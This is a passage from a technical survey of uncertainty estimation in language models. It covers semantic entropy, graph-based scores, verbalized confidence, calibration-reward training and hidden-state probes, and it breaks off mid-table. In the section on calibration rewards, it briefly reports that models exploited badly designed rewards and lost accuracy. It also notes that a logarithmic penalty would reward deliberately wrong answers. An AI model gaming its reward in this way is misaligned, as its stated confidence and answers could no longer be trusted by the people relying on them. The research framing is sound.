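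A looser rule can make the entropy depend on the order of the answers. For some experiments, Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would group "1998" with either "1 October 1998" or "5 March 1998", although the two full dates contradict each other. Their procedure compares each new answer with only the first member of each existing group. If "1998" comes first, all three answers join one group and the entropy is zero. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "5 March 1998" starts a second group and the entropy is 0.64. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, criticise this kind of grouping because it depends on order and is sensitive to mistakes in the entailment checks.

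Longer texts have to be split into separate claims first, because two paragraphs can agree on some facts and disagree on others. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. A language model split the biographies into 150 factual claims, 45 of which were false according to manual checks. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times without being shown the claim. Each claim's score was the semantic entropy of the set containing the three answers and the claim itself, averaged over the six questions.

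The discrete version had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only after the most doubtful 20% of claims had been discarded. The main source of errors was the question-writing step, since the questions sometimes missed the point of the claim. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Each claim needs 18 new answers, and the biographies contained about seven claims each, so checking one biography took roughly 130 answers.

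### Similarity graphs

Graph-based scores treat the sampled answers as points in a network and give each pair a similarity $W_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, rather than classing the pair as either the same or different. The similarities usually come from an entailment model. They can also come from embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, but Li and Du warn that two statements can have similar embeddings because they share a topic, even when their facts conflict.

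The degree of an answer is the sum of its similarities to all the sampled answers, including itself. The degree matrix lists these sums on its diagonal. An answer similar to most of the others has a high degree, and a low average degree means that the answers differ. In the Australian example, with similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the average similarity over all pairs is $(6^2+3^2+1^2)/10^2 = 0.46$. The degree-based uncertainty is one minus this average, or 0.54, which is the chance that two samples drawn at random (with replacement) name different cities.

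Two other scores use the graph Laplacian, a matrix computed from the similarities and degrees. EigV uses the matrix's eigenvalues to count the distinct meanings, allowing fractional values, and gives exactly 3 in this example. Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors to represent each answer as a point and measures how far the points lie from their centre.

Kernel language entropy is the score most similar to semantic entropy. It rescales the similarity matrix so that its eigenvalues sum to 1, then takes their entropy. With the clean groups above, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the result is again 0.90. The two scores differ when answers partly agree. Suppose seven samples give "1 October 1998" and three give "1998". Strict grouping produces an entropy of 0.61. If the similarity between the two answers is 0.8, kernel language entropy is 0.28, which better reflects the samples' agreement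 on the year.

### The cost of sampling

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) says that semantic entropy typically uses 5 to 20 samples per question. With ten samples plus the answer shown to the user, the model writes eleven answers instead of one. Running the samples in parallel can shorten the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

Comparing answers adds computation. Ten answers make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and each pair needs an entailment check in both directions. Comparing each new answer only with the first member of each existing group reduces this to at most 24 pairs for ten answers with three meanings. According to Xia and colleagues, a dedicated entailment classifier needs so much less computation than a large language model that the total depends mainly on the number of sampled answers. That no longer holds if a large model also compares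 the answers, as GPT-3.5 did in the main experiments by Farquhar and colleagues.

Sampling fewer answers takes less computation but misses more alternatives. An answer that the model gives a 10% probability is absent from 12% of sets of twenty samples, 35% of sets of ten and 59% of sets of five. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) gets more information from each sample by also using its probability. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.2, their shared meaning must have a probability of at least 0.7, even if each wording appeared only once. The method estimates semantic entropy subject to such lower bounds. The extra arithmetic takes almost no time compared with generating another answer.

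### Can one answer be enough?

Aichberger and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think so. Entropy comes from measuring uncertainty with the logarithmic score, a rule that takes the probability of every possible answer into account. If the zero-one score replaces it, which asks only whether the most probable answer was the right one, the model's uncertainty becomes

$$1 - p(y^* \mid x)$$

where $y^*$ is the most probable answer. Suppose the top answer has a probability of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 could be divided between two alternatives at 0.3 and 0.1, or among four at 0.1 each. The entropy is 0.90 in the first case and 1.23 in the second, but the zero-one uncertainty is 0.4 in both. The person reading the answer mainly needs to know whether it is right, and the way the model divides the remaining probability may not help with that.

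However, the argument concerns the probability of a wording, while the reader cares about the probability of its meaning. These are close when the answer is a single name but can differ greatly when it is a sentence, so single-answer probability should work best on short answers.

*Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared the approaches on 15 pairs of models and datasets, using five open-weight models with 2 to 40 billion parameters. The probability of one answer had an average AUROC of 0.715, which length normalisation reduced to 0.646. The degree score, with ten samples, reached 0.695. Semantic entropy reached 0.618, but its ten answers came from diverse beam search, which looks for answers that differ, so their spread did not reflect how often the model would give each one. The degree score used ordinary random sampling, so it is the fairer comparison with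 the probability of one answer.

The grading method may also have favoured sequence probability, which is computed from a single answer. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3, and ROUGE-L, like sequence probability, tends to penalise long answers. They varied the cut-off for one model, Gemma 7B, on science questions. With a cut-off of 0.1, sequence probability was at 0.726 and the degree score at 0.721. With a cut-off of 0.5, they were at 0.823 and 0.716. Sequence probability did at least as well as the degree score at every cut-off they tried, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the cut-off.

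Their own method, PRO, uses the probabilities of the $K$ most probable answers, $p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_K$, and needs no comparison of meanings:

$$\mathrm{PRO}(x) = -\log p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

This is a lower bound on predictive entropy, because every answer outside the top $K$ has a probability of at most $p_K$. With $K=1$ it reduces to the negative log-probability of one answer. PRO raised the average AUROC to 0.739, but about two thirds of that gain came from two of the 15 pairs, both with Llama 2 13B. For most of the models, generating ten answers improved AUROC very little over using one. PRO chooses $K$ with a probability cut-off tuned on about 100 labelled questions for each pair.

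Results from *The Origins of Stochasticity* show that the better approach can change with the model. These are AUROC figures for short answers to TriviaQA questions:

| Score | Answers needed | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | One | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity | One | 0.710 | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.606 |
| Mean token entropy | One | 0.694 | 0.825 | 0.581 | 0.590 |
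| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| Degree | Several | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.836 |
| Eccentricity | Several | 0.366 | 0.338 | 0.257 | 0.261 |

For Qwen3 4B, the probability of a single answer (MSP) scored nine points higher than the best graph score and took a fraction of the computation. For Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 24 points lower. The degree score and EigV ranked first when results were averaged over seven metrics and three tasks (trivia, mathematics and programming), and MSP came next, but an average like this hides the reversal between models.

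The calibration figures in the same paper suggest a partial explanation. For Llama 3.2 3B, the calibration error and the Brier score of MSP were both 0.518, close to the model's accuracy. The smaller Llama model shows the same pattern, which appears when nearly every answer has a confidence close to zero. Long outputs would cause this. For example, if the models kept writing after giving the answer, MSP would mostly measure the extra text. But MARS, which should give such text less weight, reached only 0.584 on the larger Llama model, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

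Eccentricity was far below 0.5 on all four models. An uninformative score would be near 0.5, so eccentricity does contain information, and reversing its direction would give values between 0.63 and 0.74. The experiment may have used the scale in the wrong direction, so these figures are weak evidence against eccentricity itself.

Sampling methods gained more than MSP when the model reasoned before answering. With step-by-step reasoning, the AUROC of MSP for Qwen3 1.7B rose only from 0.676 to 0.692, while semantic entropy rose from 0.699 to 0.806 and the degree score from 0.699 to 0.844. The paper suggests that repeated reasoning chains give the sampling methods more to compare, while a single chain can't be compared with others. Many current models reason before they answer, so this result may matter more in practice than the short-answer comparison.

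Harder questions can reverse the ranking again. Xia and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with 20 samples per question. On TriviaQA, scores based on entailment between samples did best and perplexity did poorly. On SimpleQA, rejecting more answers using entailment-based similarity or discrete semantic entropy didn't improve accuracy. Length-normalised entropy, which uses the same samples but doesn't group them by meaning, had the best area under the rejection-accuracy curve on SimpleQA. Llama 3.1 8B also graded its own answers, which is a weakness of these tests.

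There is less evidence on stronger models. On TriviaQA, the seven text-only scores for DeepSeek-V3 had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58, at best little better than guessing. *The Origins of Stochasticity* reports better average performance on TriviaQA for DeepSeek-V3 than for the small models, but that average includes metrics that rise with the model's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues cite findings that stronger models make fewer errors but that these errors are subtler and harder to detect, which could explain the low AUROCs.

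Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, obtained more encouraging results with five samples per question. They extracted the final answer from each sample and computed the entropy of the answer counts. The AUROC was 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.793 for GPT-4o mini and 0.643 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.77, because the model made few errors.

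They also found that semantic entropy did no better than these simple counts, but their version grouped answers by exact match after tidying up the format, which made the two scores nearly identical by design. Exact matching is reasonable for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but this result doesn't show that grouping by meaning is unnecessary for free text. The tasks were also unlike open factual questions. The AUROC was 0.963 on tasks such as writing a list in a required format, but 0.656 on multiple-choice questions, the closest of the three kinds of task to factual question answering.

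## Asking the model how sure it is

Sampling measures uncertainty indirectly, through disagreement among answers. Self-checking estimators ask the model directly, which usually takes only a few extra tokens. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when a prompt asks whether a proposed answer is true or false. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the predicted probability, before the model answers, that it will answer correctly. Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its output, either as a percentage or as a phrase such as "very likely".

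| Method | Sample prompt | Score | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Question: What is the capital of Australia? Proposed answer: Sydney. Is this (A) true or (B) false? | Probability of "A" as the next token | Token probabilities |
| P(IK) | What is the capital of Australia? | Output of a small extra layer that predicts success | Model weights and graded training questions |
| Verbalized confidence | Question: What is the capital of Australia? Your answer: Sydney. How likely is this to be correct? Reply with a percentage only. | The number in the reply | Text only |

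The model may put some probability on tokens other than "A" and "B", so researchers usually divide the probability of "A" by the total for the two options. If "A" has a probability of 0.56 and "B" 0.24, P(True) is 0.56/0.80, or 0.70. When an interface doesn't provide these probabilities, an experimenter can estimate them by requesting the verdict many times, but that brings back the extra computation of sampling. P(IK) also has a text-only version, in which the experimenter asks the model how likely it is to answer correctly.

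### The first experiments

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True) and P(IK). The paper used Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, mostly ones not trained to act as assistants. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Twenty worked examples made it reasonably well calibrated but improved its AUROC much less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

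For the largest models, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall. But models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than their own. A model's own wrong answers may be harder for it to reject because it had already assigned them enough probability to generate them.

To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, then fine-tuned the whole model, along with the extra layer, to predict from the question alone what fraction were right. This target is the chance of a right answer, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three quarters of the time if it picked a number in that range at random.

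On new trivia questions, P(IK) from the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864. On arithmetic, which the model had not trained on, the AUROC was 0.928, but the Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data cut that Brier score to 0.042. So the trivia-trained model could already rank arithmetic questions well, but its probabilities were inaccurate. It did worse on a story-completion task, with an AUROC of 0.606 and a Brier score of 0.431, compared with the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

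### Clustering on a few values

Verbalized confidence works with any model that returns text, but the numbers often vary little. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It states 95% confidence in 90 of its answers, of which 58 are right, and 50% in the other ten, of which two are right. Its average confidence is about 30 points too high. Its AUROC is only 0.58, because in most pairs of one right and one wrong answer, both have the same stated confidence. An operator could discard the ten doubtful answers but would have no basis for choosing the next ten to discard.

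*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that on some tasks, models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points above the confidence computed from token probabilities, so the token probabilities reflected uncertainty that the stated numbers left out. All five models were still overconfident when the request was rephrased as a question about percentages, though the degree of overconfidence depended on the task.

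A model can state its confidence in phrases instead of numbers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt lists ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a range of ten percentage points. This makes replies easier to interpret but limits the score to ten values.

Some replies contain no usable confidence estimate, so experimenters have to decide how to score them. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, entered 50% in these cases. A model that often departs from the requested format can therefore get many 50% scores that never appeared in its replies.

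### Newer and larger models

The best commercial models use more of the scale. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 of them for an answer and a probability on each of 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, particular words in well-known texts, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 gave confidences across the whole range, and its answers were right more often when its confidence was higher. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidences were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. The prompt defined 25% as a random guess, which may explain the lower cluster.

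Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting and 0.141 at its low one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Five of the 15 models did worse than that baseline.

These scores partly reflect accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105, compared with 0.208 for stating 70.5% every time. Gemini and the volunteer have almost the same score, but varying the stated confidence improved the volunteer's score much more than Gemini's.

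Average confidence can also match accuracy simply because a test is easy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several models on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Claude Fable 5 had the same accuracy, but its stated confidence averaged 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 97.8%, but it was right only 84.3% of the time. The questions supplied the evidence, so they didn't test what the models remembered.

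SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, includes a calibration test for closed-book questions. The test prompts the model for a percentage confidence with each answer and compares these percentages with the model's accuracy. According to a web summary titled *SimpleQA*, higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy in all the models tested, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, but the test also showed overconfidence.

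More recent results on such questions are mostly about accuracy. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) removes erroneous and ambiguous questions from the original set, and its main metrics don't use stated confidence. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of this set correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 about 46%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses a closed-book test called AA-Omniscience. The test records whether the model is right, is wrong or abstains, but doesn't require it to state its confidence as a percentage. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. That could mean 65% right and 8% wrong, or 78% right and 21% wrong. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones,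 and its net score was about the same.

### Training on graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether training on graded answers could improve on prompting. They collected about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets, had six open-weight models with 7 or 13 billion parameters answer them, and graded the answers. They trained each model to predict whether an answer was right. In their best method, the model reads the question and answer and chooses between "yes" and "no", much as in P(True). The training changes only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of weights added to the model. The original model still writes the answers, so their accuracy stays the same.

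A penalty during training kept the adapted model's predictions close to the original model's. It reduced calibration error from 0.299 to 0.108 but barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.702 without the penalty and 0.716 with it.

The main test used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the open-ended questions, the weakest fine-tuned model separated right from wrong answers better than the strongest model did with prompting alone. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat the simpler methods, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. Verbalized confidence ranked answers about as well as some of the weaker fine-tuned methods, but stayed poorly calibrated even after rescaling.

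The adapters also coped with several changes in the questions:

- **New subjects.** The training data contained almost no social science, but the scores worked about as well there as in other subjects.
- **New formats.** Training on multiple-choice questions and testing on open ones was harder than the reverse. Even so, the adapted model outperformed a probe trained on open questions.
- **Unanswerable questions.** The adapted models gave these lower confidence than prompting did, although the training data consisted of questions with known answers.

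Programming tasks were a larger change. For Mistral 7B, fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.662 to 0.851 and cut calibration error from 0.702 to 0.214. For Llama 2 7B, AUROC rose from 0.569 to 0.800, but calibration error also rose, from 0.410 to 0.464. Llama solved only 3.2% of the tasks, so an error that large means its average confidence was around 50%. The same problem affects later tests of how thresholds transfer.

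The models partly learned which questions tend to be hard. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with unrelated wrong ones but kept the original grades, the trained model still did as well as a probe, though clearly worse than with the real answers. The skill also wasn't specific to a model's own knowledge. Mistral 7B was better at judging Llama 2 7B's answers than Llama was. Kadavath and colleagues had found a small advantage for models predicting their own success, so the evidence for special self-knowledge is weak. An open-weight model can therefore score answers from a commercial one.

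### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a model to answer and state its confidence together. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. This is one way in which post-training can damage calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty:

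$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 100% gives an average score of 0.20, while stating 60% gives 0.36, the maximum for that answer. In general, an accurately stated probability $p$ gives an average score of $p^2$, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

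A logarithmic penalty lacks this property. The same 60% answer would earn −0.07 on average even with accurate confidence, so the model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions come with paragraphs of evidence, some of which they removed. They then tested it on six other datasets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA:

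| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

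RLCR ranked answers almost as well on the other datasets as on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was seven times as large. It was still better calibrated than the alternatives on those datasets. When RLCR was trained on mathematics, its calibration error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere, and its ranking also got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.67 to 0.60.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Without this analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model with the ordinary reward reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

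*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward differently, by averaging rewards across users who accept different levels of risk. If all risk levels are equally common, the average is the formula above. Other mixtures of users give other valid rewards.

The choice of reward can affect accuracy too. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploited badly designed rewards, losing accuracy mainly on harder questions. Some rewards that resisted this still tended to make models overconfident, and others underconfident. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

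### Expressing variation faithfully

All this training aims to make a model state the probability that its answer is right. A model can instead state how consistently it gives that answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) call an answer faithful if its wording matches the share of sampled answers that don't contradict it. If a model names Canberra in six of ten samples, "It is likely that the capital is Canberra" is faithful, because they use "likely" for shares between 55% and 70%. Saying only "The capital is Canberra" would be correct but unfaithful.

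Faithful Uncertainty Tuning needs no reference answers. The method samples ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, measures how much they agree, and adds a phrase to each answer expressing a matching level of certainty. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to include such a phrase in a single answer, so it doesn't have to sample several answers every time someone asks a question.

They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means that wording and agreement are unrelated. On PopQA, the source of the training questions, OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 with an ordinary prompt and 0.58 with a prompt that asked for uncertainty. Training raised the score to 0.78. The trained model also scored 0.76 on Google queries and 0.77 on TriviaQA, but its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points across the three datasets. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested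 a related idea on the smaller Gemma 3 4B with less success. Its pre-registered experiment gave a negative result, and the method worked only after a later change.

Some faithful answers can be misread. When the most probable answer has little support, the trained model may write that it is "unlikely" that a certain person directed a film. A reader could take this as a denial, even though that person is the model's best guess.

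Faithfulness also doesn't require the answer to be right. To be faithful, a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten samples should say it is certain. Training on answers graded for correctness could teach it to lower that confidence, but training on agreement among samples would reinforce it.

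## Reading correctness from a model's hidden states

A probe is also trained on graded answers, but training it does not change the model that wrote them. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, each list contains 4,096 numbers. The probe uses some of these numbers to predict whether the answer is right.

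### Training and using a probe

1. The model answers questions with known answers, and a grader marks each answer. In most of their experiments, Stacey and colleagues used 1,800 examples.
2. The experimenter saves the hidden states of each answer's tokens from one layer, such as the 16th.
3. Averaging these hidden states gives one list, $\bar h$, which has the same length however long the answer is. This step is called pooling.
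4. A small classifier learns to predict the grade from $\bar h$. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes $\hat c = \sigma(w^\top \bar h + b)$. Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in $\bar h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets $w$ and $b$.
5. When a new question arrives, the model answers it as usual. The system pools the hidden states from the same layer, and the classifier turns them into a confidence.

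Step 5 adds almost no computation and needs no repeated answers, but it requires access to the model's hidden states, which commercial interfaces generally don't provide. For models whose hidden states are unavailable, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, pass the question and the finished answer through a separate open-weight model and train the probe on that model's hidden states. Kapoor and colleagues' finding that one model can judge another's answers suggests that this need not reduce accuracy much.

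### What different probes use

Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations) in 2023. The classifier has three small layers of 256, 128 and 64 units between the hidden state and the output. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has about 1.1 million weights, compared with the model's 8 billion. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell fed ready-made true and false statements to two models, trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on a sixth. The experiment therefore measured whether true text can be told from false text by the hidden states it produces, which is a different task from spotting a model's own mistakes.

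Other probes use attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Lookback Lens uses the share of attention that goes to the prompt. This makes most sense when the prompt contains a document that the answer should follow, which is not the case for closed-book questions. Uhead feeds attention weights and token probabilities into a small transformer.

Density methods measure how far a hidden state lies from those seen in training. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the basic score, the Mahalanobis distance, as

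$$U^{\mathrm{MD}} = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average training hidden state and $\Sigma$ records how much the numbers vary, separately and together. With a single number, a training mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 would score $(16-10)^2/2^2 = 9$. If the standard deviation were 6, it would score only 1.

A large distance means that an input is unfamiliar, but the model can still answer it correctly. A popular misconception can also be close to the centre of the training data. The relative version subtracts the input's distance to a large body of general text, so that text which is unusual everywhere doesn't get a high score for that reason alone. SATMD and SATRMD compute the ordinary and relative distances at each layer, then train a classifier on them using graded answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence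 in LLMs?* (2026) explains that the HUQ methods combine a distance with a token-probability score by converting both to ranks.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a linear probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. The experimenter samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and trains the probe to predict it from the hidden states of a single answer. This requires no correctness labels, and the trained probe can be used without sampling several answers. Like semantic entropy, however, the probe misses errors that the model makes consistently. The paper reports that these probes generalise better than probes trained on correctness.

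### ProbeDrift

Researchers had found contradictory evidence on whether probes generalise, partly because they tested different probes on different kinds of shift. Stacey and colleagues built a common test, ProbeDrift, and trained over 2,000 probes with it. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with the same amount of training data in each of five settings.

For tests on short answers, which averaged two words, the five settings were:

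- **In-distribution:** training data from the same dataset as the test questions.
- **Leave-one-out:** 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, covering both question answering and summarisation.
- **One dataset, same task:** MedQUAD, a collection of medical questions.
- **Several datasets, different task:** three summarisation datasets.
- **One dataset, different task:** SamSum, a set of dialogues to summarise.

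These are the prediction rejection ratios (PRR) for Llama, averaged over three short-answer datasets, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect:

| Method | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
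| Uhead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| SATRMD | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Sequence probability needs no training data, so its result is the same in every column. The middle-layer probe scores 0.06 higher when trained on 1,800 graded in-distribution examples, but 0.11 to 0.31 lower when trained on data from elsewhere. HUQ-SATMD, which uses sequence probability as an input, was the only trained method to beat it under any shift, by 0.02 in the leave-one-out setting. On Gemma, the middle-layer probe scored below sequence probability even in-distribution (0.58 against 0.64).

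TriviaQA, the closest of the three datasets to plain factual recall, shows the same pattern. The middle-layer probe for Llama started at 0.74, then fell to 0.48 in the leave-one-out setting and to 0.33 after training on dialogue summaries. Sequence probability stayed at 0.69. It suits two-word answers because they contain little besides the fact.

The results don't fall steadily from left to right, because training on three summarisation datasets worked better than training on one set of medical questions, although the medical questions belong to the same task. Variety in the training data may explain this, but the datasets also differ in subject, difficulty and answer length. Chance also affects the main results, since each comes from a single training run. When Stacey and colleagues repeated one of the summarisation-trained experiments five times on a smaller set of tests, the average was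 0.22, compared with 0.30 from the single run. The differences among the last three columns therefore mean little, but the drop from the first column is much too large to be noise.

On long answers, which averaged about 38 words, almost no method worked out of distribution. The middle-layer probe for Llama had a PRR of 0.32 in distribution, but between 0.03 and 0.12 out of distribution. Sequence probability scored −0.01. Sampling methods did little better, with the best graph-based scores reaching 0.10 and semantic entropy 0.04.

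### Choices that matter only under shift

Stacey and colleagues then changed one part of the probe at a time. Two choices made a clear difference, as these averages over six models show:

| Choice | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over answer tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last layer, average over answer tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
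| Middle layer, last answer token only | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

On matching data, these choices make a difference of only 0.02 to 0.04, which a researcher might reasonably ignore. On a different task, they remove more than half of the remaining signal. Later layers did better than the middle layer for Qwen-2.5-3B, so the middle layer isn't best for every model.

Middle layers may work better because the last layers specialise in choosing the next token. The last layers' hidden states would then depend heavily on wording and format, which change from task to task. Averaging across tokens may help because any single token carries a lot of information about its own position and wording. A randomly chosen answer token did about as well out of distribution as the last one, so the last token does not summarise the answer better than other answer tokens.

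The type of classifier mattered much less. With middle-layer hidden states, most designs had similar results under shift. Linear probes were the exception, because their results depended on the training method. A linear probe trained by repeated small adjustments to its weights had a PRR of 0.26 on a different task. Solving directly for the best-fitting weights gave a PRR of 0.05, although the formula was the same. Quadrupling the training data raised the SAPLMA probe's result on a different task only from 0.30 to 0.32.

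### Why the signal fails to transfer

Linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately can perform well, so hidden states still contain information about correctness when the questions change. When a probe trained on one dataset fails on another, the cause must therefore be the relationship it learned between hidden states and correctness.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers and could be plotted as a point on a map. Right answers might lie north of wrong ones on summaries, but east of wrong ones on trivia. A probe trained on summaries would use only the north–south position, which carries no information about whether a trivia answer is right. If the right trivia answers instead lay south of the wrong ones, the probe would rank them lower. The PRR would then be negative, as it was for several methods in the ProbeDrift tests.

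Stacey and colleagues made real maps of this kind by finding the two directions in Llama's hidden states that best predicted the grades in the training data. On TriviaQA, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the grades when the directions came from TriviaQA, and 0.27 when they came from summarisation. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with long answers, the correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.09.

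*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found a similar failure with a newer model, Gemma 3 12B. It compared a linear probe with one that also learns a short sequence of artificial prompt tokens, training each on two question-answering datasets and testing it on a third. Both probes performed poorly, and only the test on TriviaQA gave a clearly meaningful result. Because both training and testing used question answering, a switch from summarising to answering questions can't fully explain the failures in ProbeDrift.

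### The grader in the training data

A probe learns to predict the grades it is trained on, which in the main ProbeDrift results came from AlignScore, the small model that checks whether one text supports another. When Stacey and colleagues trained probes on GPT-5's grades instead for short answers, the leave-one-out PRR rose from 0.52 to 0.56, even though AlignScore still graded the test. GPT-5's grades therefore seem to be a slightly better training signal.

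The change had a much larger effect on the long PubMedQA answers:

| Grader in training | Grader in testing | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
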